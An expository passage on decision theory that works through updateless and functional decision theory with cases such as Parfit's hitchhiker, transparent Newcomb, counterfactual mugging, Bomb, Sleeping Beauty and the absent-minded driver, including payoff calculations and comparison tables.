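In Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, the agent chooses without having seen anything that depends on the prediction. In other problems it first sees something, such as a demand for money or a visibly full box, and the predictor has already forecast how it would respond. The agent's response then helps determine whether it ever makes that observation. Before the observation, the agent can ask which response would bring the best results overall. Once it takes the observation as given, a different response may look best. An updateless agent keeps to the earlier answer by choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make, and following it.

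### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit published a case of this kind in 1984. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a version in which an agent is dying in a desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

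Once the agent is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and gains it nothing, so causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend keeping the money. An agent that follows either theory, and foresees that it will keep the money, cannot honestly promise to pay. The driver leaves it behind 99% of the time, so its expected loss is $990,000. An agent that will keep its promise dies only if the driver mistakes it for a liar, so its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

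### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In another version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees the million, CDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT does too, because the choice is no evidence about contents the agent can already see.

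Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends leaving the thousand. An FDT agent that sees a full box uses this observation only to identify that it is choosing its output for a full box. It does not treat the million as settled when it compares the options. Let q be its confidence that it would take the thousand if the large box were empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,000 + $10q, and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q. An agent facing an empty box should take the thousand, so q should be 1, and the two options are worth $990,010 and $11,000.

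Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the hitchhiker problem again. The million corresponds to the rescue, and leaving the thousand corresponds to paying the driver. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to presentation, since the money is vivid in one story and death in the other, and cheating a rescuer also seems immoral. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that one-boxers do better here but still considers two-boxing rational, because it guarantees an extra $1,000. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should also refuse to pay the driver, at least if morality and reputation are set aside.

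Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from commitment. Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to one-boxing if given notice, and if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had. In the philosophy thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett rejects this as a general principle. In Barnett's example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to a customer. Anyone who registered last year gets $100 off, but the customer can't remember whether they did. If the probability that they registered is p, joining is worth $50p − $50(1 − p) = $100p − $50. Registering would have been sensible, but joining as though one had registered is a mistake when p is below one half. The discount depends on what the customer actually did. The argument from commitment therefore needs a predictor that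 responds to the agent's policy, as in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box depend on what the agent would do.

The problem must also specify what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts only whether the agent will take one box, an agent could make every forecast wrong by one-boxing when the large box is empty and two-boxing when it is full. No predictor could then be 99% accurate. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the contradiction by forbidding such policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, by MacDermott and colleagues, instead makes the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, a question that has an answer whatever the agent actually sees.

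### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler version of Retro Blackmail. The virus, the sums of $150 million and $100 million, and the risk-averse researcher are the same, but the agent has no chance to rewrite itself after the researcher obtains its code. The researcher can predict the agent's behavior perfectly, and the agent has a day to pay once the virus is released.

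Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent $50 million, so CDT and EDT recommend it. The researcher foresees that the agent will pay and releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing never faces the demand and loses nothing. CDT would also recommend adopting that policy before the researcher obtains the code. In Retro Blackmail, however, the agent can adopt it only afterward, when it can no longer influence the code the researcher studies.

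Refusal works because the researcher responds to it. Suppose a reckless researcher would release the virus against known refusers with probability s. Refusing would then cost an average of s × $150 million, while being known to pay would cost $100 million, so refusing is better only if s is below two thirds.

The same reasoning can favor making threats. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of Alice, who threatens to take revenge if Bob steals from her, even though revenge would hurt her too. Suppose she loses 10 from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge, and her threat reduces the chance of theft from 50% to 2%. She loses an average of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 with the threat and 0.5 × 10 = 5 without it. But once Bob has stolen something, revenge only adds to her loss. In standard game theory, the threat is irrational because plans can't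 include steps that would not be worth taking when the time came, whereas an updateless Alice carries out the threat.

### The updateless rule

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the ways the world might turn out, and let π be a policy. Its value is

EU(π) = P(w₁; π) × u(w₁) + P(w₂; π) × u(w₂) + …

P(w₁; π) is the probability the agent assigns, before observing anything, to the world turning out as w₁ if the agent follows π. The semicolon does not specify whether "if the agent follows π" is meant evidentially, causally or logically. The agent finds the policy with the highest value, and when it observes o, it performs the act that this policy assigns to o.

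For most decisions, choosing a policy in advance gives the same advice as updating on the evidence. A policy's expected utility is a sum with one part for each observation, which is the probability of that observation times the average utility that follows it. Usually, what the agent would do after one observation doesn't affect the probability of any observation or what happens after the others, so the agent can maximize each part separately, as an updating agent does. For example, someone who plans to take an umbrella if it looks cloudy will make the same choice as someone who looks outside and then decides.

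A predictor can break this separation in two ways. In the hitchhiker, transparent-box and blackmail cases, the agent's response to an observation changes how likely that observation is. In counterfactual mugging, discussed below, the agent's response to one observation changes the payoff after a different one. Soares and Fallenstein argue that, judged by the agent's prior beliefs, choosing a policy can't do worse than acting on updated beliefs, since always acting on updated beliefs is itself one of the possible policies.

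### Wei Dai's theory and its revision

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. It combines policy choice with the idea that an agent controls the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out two versions formally. The agent represents the worlds it cares about as a list of programs, and its utility function ranks the possible histories of running them. The agent also has a "mathematical intuition" M, which assigns probabilities to those histories assuming the agent's algorithm gives a certain output. Dai did not specify how M would work.

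In the first version, an agent that receives input X compares its possible outputs. The value of output Y is

EU(Y) = M(X, Y, E₁) × U(E₁) + M(X, Y, E₂) × U(E₂) + …

where E₁, E₂ and so on are combined histories of all the programs. The agent doesn't discard programs that never give it input X. They stay in the sum, because some of them may contain a predictor that is working out what the agent would do on receiving X.

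Dai then found that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses $10 or $20. A simulation of the agent sees the opposite result, and the agent gets its chosen amount only if the simulation makes the same choice. Let p be the agent's probability that it would choose $10 on the opposite result. If it treats its choices on the two results as independent, choosing $10 has an expected value of 10p dollars and choosing $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − p) dollars. When p is above two thirds, it chooses $10. It may do the same on the other result by the same reasoning, and so get $10 when it could have had $20.

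The revised version, UDT 1.1, evaluates whole input-output mappings. The four mappings here are $10 on both results, $20 on both, and two mixed mappings that pay nothing. The agent picks $20 on both. It makes this choice before considering its input, then uses the input only to look up its act. The first version could coordinate too, but only if its designer built the coordination into M. The revision requires a much larger search. An agent with two acts and ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. The formula therefore defines an ideal choice that a practical program would need to approximate.

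UDT and FDT usually agree, but they have different ways of supposing that the agent's algorithm has a certain output. FDT does this by intervening on a graph. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai preferred something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on the output while uncertain about the relevant mathematics.

### Counterfactual mugging

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a case in which the updateless agent pays and gets nothing in return. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor explains these rules and asks for the $100.

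Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings no gain. If the predictor is right with probability r about both payers and refusers, paying is still the better policy before the toss whenever r exceeds 50.5%.

CDT stops recommending payment at a different time than EDT does. The table, based on the analysis in *Updateless Decision Theory*, shows what each theory recommends at each time if the agent can bind itself then. It assumes that the agent is sure it isn't the predictor's simulation.

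| When the agent decides | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines it | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the examination, before learning the result | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After learning that the coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

A CDT agent stops wanting to commit once it can no longer influence the examination, but an EDT agent still sees its choice as evidence about the forecast until it learns that the forecast no longer affects its payoff.

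Barnett considers two objections to paying. The first is that a swindler could toss the coin repeatedly until it landed tails and then ask for money. This is a different problem, because a payer would have no chance of a reward. An updateless agent that knew about the trick would refuse. But to pay in the original problem, the agent needs good reason to believe that the predictor would have paid on heads.

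The second objection is that only the actual world matters, and there the agent gives away $100 for nothing. Barnett accepts this cost but concedes having no compelling argument for paying in this case. The support for paying comes indirectly from the hitchhiker problem, where an agent that ignores the fact that it has reached the city can make a credible promise and survive. But the hitchhiker pays for a rescue it has received, while the agent in counterfactual mugging pays for a reward it knows it will never get. A person could consistently accept the first payment and reject the second.

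### Plans, promises and the toxin puzzle

David Gauthier proposed one rule that draws this line. He argued in 1994 that an agent should keep an assurance if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never given one. Paying the driver passes this test because the agent ends up alive, though $1,000 poorer. Carrying out a failed threat does not, because the failure and the revenge leave Alice worse off than if she had never threatened Bob. Paying after the coin lands tails fails for the same reason. Gauthier's test supports some of the updateless agent's promises without requiring it to make sacrifices for possibilities it knows did not occur.

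In 1990, Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even when it would choose differently if starting afresh. A more cautious planner, whom McClennen called sophisticated, expects to be tempted later and rules out any plan it would abandon. A sophisticated hitchhiker dies because it knows it wouldn't pay once rescued and so doesn't promise to.

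Kavka's toxin puzzle tests these views because its reward depends only on the agent's intention at midnight. Kavka concluded that a person who expects to have no reason to drink the toxin cannot intend to drink it. A resolute agent can, because it regards its plan to drink as a reason to drink. If the scanner can tell the two kinds of agent apart, the policy of drinking in Kavka's original version is worth $1,000,000 minus a day of painful illness, and the policy of not drinking is worth nothing.

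Parfit drew a different lesson from a case in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Barnett replies that the man's later behavior, including letting the robber escape, is also rational if it is part of the best plan. The man still needs the drug because choosing a good policy helps only if the other party can detect it, and the robber can't read his policy and would not believe a calm refusal.

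### Bomb

MacAskill's 2019 critique of FDT contains the best-known case against ignoring what one has observed. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is safe but costs $100. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted the agent would take the right one. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note saying that it had predicted the agent would take the right box and had therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

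CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the bomb, because if the agent's algorithm had that output, the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty. MacAskill appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act must choose the act with the best outcome.

Defenders of FDT answer by comparing the average results of each policy. Agents who would take the left box find a bomb in it once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise save the $100 that agents who would take the right box always pay. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $100 trillion trillion. If the predictor were only 99% accurate, taking the right box would be the better policy for anyone who values their life at more than $10,000.

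They can also point out that the principle has an implication that many of its supporters don't want. Once in the city, the hitchhiker knows exactly what paying will bring, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires it to keep the $1,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay must give up the principle or restrict it.

FDT's recommendation also depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw the same note, its response is the output the real agent is now choosing, and FDT gives the answer MacAskill describes. If it saw no note, the agent can follow a policy of going left without a note and right with one. FDT would recommend that policy because it almost always saves the $100 and never leads to the bomb.

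In the version where the simulation includes the note, it is good on average to be an agent who would take the bomb. MacAskill can accept this and still ask why an agent that is certain it is in the unlucky case should die for the sake of cases that did not happen. Restricting the principle with a test like Gauthier's would let the hitchhiker pay and the agent in Bomb avoid the left box, but some predictors could then exploit or penalize the agent where an updateless agent would do better.

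### Which prior, and how far back

The updateless rule requires the agent to use its prior but does not specify which prior. Suppose, in counterfactual mugging, that the coin landed tails a century before anyone built the agent, and the programmers included that fact in its initial beliefs. The agent refuses to pay if it reasons from those beliefs, but pays if it reasons from beliefs containing no evidence at all.

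Meacham chose the second kind of starting point in 2010. In his cohesive decision theory, the agent uses its "ur-priors", the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. Some philosophers think only one set of ur-priors is reasonable, and others think that agents can reasonably differ. If they can differ, two agents with the same evidence and the same goals may have to act differently forever, because learning changes which part of the policy applies but never changes the beliefs that selected it. Under a good policy, the agent's actions still depend on what it learns, but it keeps making sacrifices for possibilities that it once took seriously and now knows to be false.

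The philosopher Preston Greene objects that Meacham changes the wrong thing. He argues that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem and cooperators in the twin dilemma reason from an earlier time, when their policy could still influence the prediction or the copy, and that they don't need to forget what they know to do this. Barnett agrees and proposes a policy-based form of CDT in which the agent uses its current beliefs but treats events that occurred after it acquired its policy as still undecided.

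Barnett places the policy in the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure, such as its original source code. Without this limit, the policy might extend back to the beginning of time in a deterministic universe. The limit affects whether copies should cooperate. Suppose a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard and two students build agents that run it. The whiteboard is a common physical source of both policies, so Barnett's theory recommends that the agents cooperate with each other. Now suppose the professor only asks the students to build agents that use their favorite decision theory, and both students happen to write the same algorithm. Neither agent's policy causes the other's, so the theory recommends defecting. FDT treats the two pairs alike because the agents in each pair run the same algorithm.

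Another difficulty arises if the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may consider both answers equally likely and want to commit to paying. Once it calculates the digit, it knows the other answer was never possible. To stay updateless, it must reason as if it lacked some of its mathematical knowledge, and there is no accepted account of how much.

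### What the theories intervene on and whether they update

MacDermott and colleagues classify these theories using causal graphs with separate nodes for the agent's act, D, and its decision rule, R. If O is what the agent has observed, EDT maximizes E(U | D, O) and CDT maximizes E(U | do(D), O). FDT maximizes E(U | do(R)), without conditioning on O. FDT also uses a logical graph, in which changing the rule changes it for every copy, whereas in the physical graph that CDT uses, changing one agent's rule does not change its twin's.

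| Theory | What the agent sets or conditions on | Updates on observations? | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | Yes | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act in a physical graph | Yes | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updating FDT | Sets the act in a logical graph | Yes | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
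| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | No | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule in a physical graph | No | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule in a logical graph | No | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

The table separates two features that FDT combines. All the updateless theories one-box when the million is visible, whatever kind of graph they use. In the twin dilemma, the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so updating makes no difference and the result depends on whether the theory links the agent's choice to its twin's. An agent that chose a rule but still conditioned on the full box would take both boxes. To behave as it would have committed to behave, it has to choose a rule and also evaluate that rule without conditioning on what it sees.

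The entry for updateless CDT in Newcomb's problem assumes that the agent's rule physically influences the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein doubt this when someone has already copied the agent's code, and they conclude that an agent following updateless CDT would still pay in Retro Blackmail. Barnett identifies the rule with the original code and concludes that the agent would refuse.

MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the probabilities it needs. An EDT agent could watch similar agents and record what they see, do and receive. A CDT agent could assign acts to similar agents at random, as in a medical trial, provided that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. An updateless CDT agent could assign whole decision rules at random. An FDT agent needs to know the effects of changing an algorithm everywhere at once, and no one knows what experiment would reveal them.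 MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It needs no causal information and seems to disagree with FDT only in doubtful cases such as the smoking lesion.

Sjölander's framework, published in June 2026, uses separate nodes for the theory an agent holds, its beliefs about the world and its act. This makes it possible to distinguish a bad theory from mistaken beliefs when comparing the results of teaching each theory to a population. Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", under which agents maximize their own expected utility rather than the average in their population. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, and everyone knows which group they are in. Under CDT, as Sjölander defines it, everyone should smoke, including the 40% for whom it is bad, whereas under personal decision theory only the people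 who benefit should smoke.

Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is optimal if agents' beliefs are correct and holding a theory affects their utility only through their acts. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can detect which theory an agent holds. Personal decision theory then recommends two-boxing and does no better than CDT. The framework covers single choices made without first observing something, such as a full box, so it does not compare updating with updateless theories. However, judging theories by the results of teaching them would also favor one-boxing with transparent boxes, if teaching them changed the predictor's forecasts enough to make up for the lost $1,000.

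## Not knowing which copy one is

In most of the problems so far, the agent knew whether it was the original, a copy or a predictor's simulation. But an exact copy has the same memories as the original and may see the same surroundings, so neither may be able to tell which one it is. A "self-locating" belief is a belief about which of several indistinguishable copies one is, or which of several indistinguishable moments one is in. Philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs, and the answer can change what an agent should do.

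### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga published the standard puzzle about self-locating belief in 2000. Researchers put a volunteer, Sleeping Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

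| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirders | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) gives an argument for each side. Halfers say that Beauty always knew she would wake up, so waking gives her no new evidence and her credence in heads should stay at one half. Thirders point out that if researchers ran the experiment every week, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

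The frequency argument is not decisive, because it counts awakenings. If one counts experiments instead, about half would involve heads. Halfers have a difficulty if Beauty learns that it is Monday, because the usual rule for updating then raises their confidence in heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. This seems too high, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. The same rule raises a thirder's confidence to one half. Some philosophers, known as double halfers, keep their confidence in heads at one half before and after Beauty learns the day, but they have to give up the usual rule.

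Each answer corresponds to a general principle. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers that actually exist in some reference class. This makes Beauty a halfer if the class contains only her own awakenings. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers that might exist, which makes her a thirder. The principles also apply if the researchers use no drug and instead create one person after heads and two identical people after tails.

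*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) discusses awkward consequences of both assumptions. The self-sampling assumption gives different answers for different reference classes, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If the class includes many people outside the experiment, Beauty's confidence in heads falls toward a third. The self-indication assumption favors theories that imply more observers. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is a trillion trillion times more likely.

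### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a case in which, unlike in Sleeping Beauty, the agent's choice affects how many times it faces the same decision. A driver must take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

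Suppose he can't randomize. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon his plan. But he always knew that he would reach a junction, so he has learned nothing. If he reasons this way at the first junction, he gets 0.

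He can do better by continuing with some probability p at each junction. The expected payoff is then

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it is 4/3. At a junction, however, the driver may again want to change his plan. Someone who follows it reaches the second junction two thirds as often as the first, so he should be 60% confident that he is at the first. Suppose he keeps this figure and assumes that any new p he chooses will also apply at the next junction. The value of p now appears to be

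0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

The expected payoff calculated at an intersection is highest when p is 1/3, at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. Yet a driver who used 1/3 from the start would average only 1.

The figure of 60% comes from the plan he is now rejecting. If he expects to continue with probability p at every junction, his confidence that he is at the first junction should be 1/(1 + p). Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, lets this figure change with p, and the value becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.53. This is closer to the original plan but still worse than it, with an average payoff of about 1.28 from the start.

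A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* identified the mistake as double counting. Every trip that earns anything passes through both junctions, so the formula counts its payoff twice, which makes the numerator exactly double the planned payoff. The denominator is the average number of junctions the driver reaches, so the formula favors rules under which he reaches fewer junctions, even though reaching a junction doesn't reduce his payoff.

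Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that the case is a paradox. They hold that a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there, so he should treat his choice at the other as fixed. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3, expects to follow that plan at the other junction, and is 60% confident that he is at the first. Exiting yields 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing yields an expected 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from the first junction and 1 from the second, so it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from his plan. Exiting would be better if he expected to continue with a higher probability, and continuing would be better if he expected to do so with a lower one.

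This restores the plan only in the sense that the driver does not want to change it. He is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so the calculation at the junction gives him no reason to randomize as planned. Wei Dai adds that in other problems there can be several choices the agent would not want to change, though only one is the best plan. If the driver can't randomize, he would want to change either choice, although continuing is the better plan. An updateless agent avoids these difficulties by carrying out the policy that looked best at the start, without considering where it is.

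Piccione and Rubinstein also question why the driver should assume that a change of mind affects only one junction, when he knows he will reason the same way at the next. If he assumes instead that the change applies at both, the only rule he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 from the start. They find both assumptions reasonable. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they conclude that "decision theory and game theory cannot give sharp answers" in such cases.

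### Which beliefs fit which decision theory

A driver reasons causally if he treats his choice at the other junction as fixed, and evidentially if he treats his present choice as a sign of what he does there. Causal decision theory (CDT) works well with thirder beliefs and evidential decision theory (EDT) with halfer beliefs, because under either pairing the driver counts a repeated decision the right number of times.

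A bet from Armstrong's paper makes this easier to see. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Let its price be x pounds. On Sunday, she can work out that buying it whenever she wakes will lose her x after heads and gain her 2(1 − x) after tails. The average is 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should want to buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. When she wakes, the highest price she will pay depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory:

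| | CDT, counting only this purchase | EDT, counting both purchases after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Thirder | £4/6, or £2/3 | £4/5 |

The second purchase after tails should be counted exactly once. A thirder using CDT counts it by giving tails a higher probability, and a halfer using EDT counts it by doubling the payoff. A thirder using EDT does both and pays too much, while a halfer using CDT does neither and pays too little.

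The same thing happens on the highway. Schwarz shows that a halfer using EDT gets back the original formula, 4p − 3p², because a trip doesn't count for more when it reaches a second junction. The driver therefore sticks to 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein note that a driver with these beliefs will abandon 2/3 if he treats his choice at the other junction as fixed. He would be two thirds confident that he was at the first junction, so exiting would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, and he would continue for certain.

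Conitzer describes how philosophers reached a similar conclusion through Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock argued that halfers would accept such bets. Suppose that on each awakening Beauty can take a bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer using CDT accepts each time, so she loses $20 if the coin lands tails. On Sunday she also accepts a bet that wins $16 on tails and loses $15 on heads. Together the bets lose her $4 however the coin lands. Kai Draper and Joel Pust replied in 2008 that only halfers who use CDT accept such bets. A halfer using EDT takes both awakenings into account and declines. Rachael Briggs then proved in 2010 that, in a certain class of cases, thirders who use CDT and halfers who use EDT are both safe from Dutch books.

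Researchers have since applied such pairings to a wider range of decisions with memory loss. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) combines EDT with a general form of double halving to define one kind of stable choice. But a choice can be stable without being the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes the causal test with thirder beliefs, but worse plans can pass it too. For example, someone who must choose twice and forgets the first choice may do best by going right both times. But if they expect to go left both times, they may see no benefit in changing only one choice.

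### Conitzer's bets against evidential reasoners

Conitzer argued in 2015 that the protection Briggs's result seems to give EDT does not extend to a slightly broader class of cases. The argument concerns situations that look different to the agent but give it equivalent reasons, so an evidential reasoner may take its choice in one as evidence of what it would choose in the other.

The following case shows how this can cost money. Researchers wake Beauty on two days, and on the second she doesn't remember the first. If a fair coin lands heads, she wakes in a white room on one day and a black room on the other. If it lands tails, she wakes in a gray room on one day and, with equal probability, a white or black room on the other. In a white or black room, but not a gray one, she can take a bet that wins $4 on heads and loses $12 on tails.

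Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. She is certain to see white at some point after heads, but has only an even chance of seeing it after tails, so she is two thirds confident in heads. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because she wakes twice whichever way the coin lands. If she follows EDT, she treats accepting the bet as evidence that she also accepts in the black room, which would bring her $8 after heads. Accepting is then worth 2/3 × $8 − 1/3 × $12 = $1.33, so she accepts. She would also accept in a black room, for the same reason.

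Over the whole experiment she wins $8 on heads and loses $12 on tails. On Sunday she also accepts a bet that loses $9 on heads and wins $11 on tails, which looks favorable at even odds. In total, she loses $1 whichever way the coin lands. A CDT agent would count only the current room's bet, value it at 2/3 × $4 − 1/3 × $12 = −$1.33, and decline it.

The error is again double counting. Beauty gets two opportunities to bet if the coin lands heads and only one otherwise, so seeing a white room already makes heads more probable. An EDT agent then also counts both bets. Halfer beliefs prevented this in the original problem because Beauty had the same evidence at every awakening, but they don't prevent it when the rooms differ.

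A defender of EDT can question how closely the two choices are linked. With these payoffs, Beauty accepts only if she is more than 75% confident that she would choose alike in both rooms. It is hard to deny that she would be that confident if the colors give her no reason to treat the rooms differently. She could also evaluate her policy without updating on the color of the room. Accepting in both rooms would then be worth 0.5 × $8 − 0.5 × $12 = −$2, so she would decline. This reasoning is still evidential, but it is updateless, so the argument counts most strongly against EDT agents that update on what they see.

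Conitzer thinks the choice of self-locating beliefs may not matter much for people who design AI systems, as long as they combine those beliefs with the right decision theory. Designers can decide what a system remembers, and may stop its parts from sharing information to protect users' privacy. They could also compare policies directly, without using self-locating probabilities, although Conitzer notes that in complex environments it helps to separate forming beliefs from making decisions.

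### Armstrong's decision without a probability

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory sets self-locating probabilities aside. Beauty uses only the ordinary probability of the coin toss, her preferences, and the fact that indistinguishable copies make the same choice. She asks which choice would be best if all the copies made it. The most she should pay for the coupon then depends on whom she cares about.

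| What Beauty cares about | Highest price | Whose odds it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The total gained by all her copies | £2/3 | Thirder |
| The average gained per copy | £1/2 | Halfer |

If Beauty cares about the average, she loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails when she buys at price x. Her expected gain is 0.5 − x, so she should pay up to half a pound. If she also includes people outside the experiment in the average, the two copies after tails count for more relative to the one after heads. With 98 other people she should pay up to about 66 pence, and the limit approaches two thirds of a pound as their number grows. The probability of tails under the self-sampling assumption rises in the same way as the reference class grows, but here the size of the group depends on whom Beauty cares about.

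A selfish Beauty might use either price, depending on whom she counts as herself. Suppose the researchers create two identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, after tails, but only one of them, chosen at random, after heads. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses nothing when only Snow White exists and Snow White buys the coupon. Beauty's expected gain at a price of £x is then 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x), so she should pay up to £2/3. If she regards whoever exists after heads as herself, she should pay only up to £1/2.

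Armstrong extends the theory to non-identical agents by having them look for a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how their choices are related that comes true if they both hold it. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both players believe they will choose alike, both cooperate and the belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect and the belief is false. Such agents may also disagree about how to divide the gains, a problem Armstrong leaves open.

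The theory shows that halfers and thirders can be answering different practical questions, but it doesn't settle how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed heads. Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool in these cases. He also accepts that a causal theorist could object to one of his principles because it seems to build in evidential reasoning. The principle requires agents to choose alike whenever the possible joint choices and their payoffs are the same, but he needs it only for selfish agents. For a Beauty who cares about all her copies, it is enough that she could commit herself on Sunday to the choice she will make when she wakes.

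### When the agent may be the predictor's simulation

Self-locating belief can also change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor predicts the choice by simulating the participant in detail. The simulated participant also seems to be sitting in front of two boxes, so a deliberating participant can't tell whether they are real or simulated. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half and assumes that the participant wants the real person to get the money either way.

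| | If the participant is real | If the participant is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one-boxing instead of two-boxing | Loses $1,000 | Puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. One-boxing has an expected causal benefit of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it. This doesn't require the choice to influence the past, since a simulated participant decides before the predictor fills the boxes. The result also doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, because CDT counts only what the present choice causes.

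One-boxing can be better even when the probability of being the simulation is much lower than one half. If that probability is s, one-boxing is better when s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, which is true when s is above about 0.1%. CDT could recommend one-boxing even with transparent boxes if the simulation also shows the participant a full box, because a participant who sees the million might still be the simulation that determines whether the real person gets it.

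Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who thinks that no simulation could be conscious will conclude that they must be real, and under CDT they will take both boxes. A simulation that copied their reasoning would reach the same conclusion, so the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. Neal says we should treat this case like one in which the predictor uses statistics. He also grants that being unsure whether one is real may violate the conditions of Newcomb's problem, since participants are supposed to know that the boxes are already full or empty.

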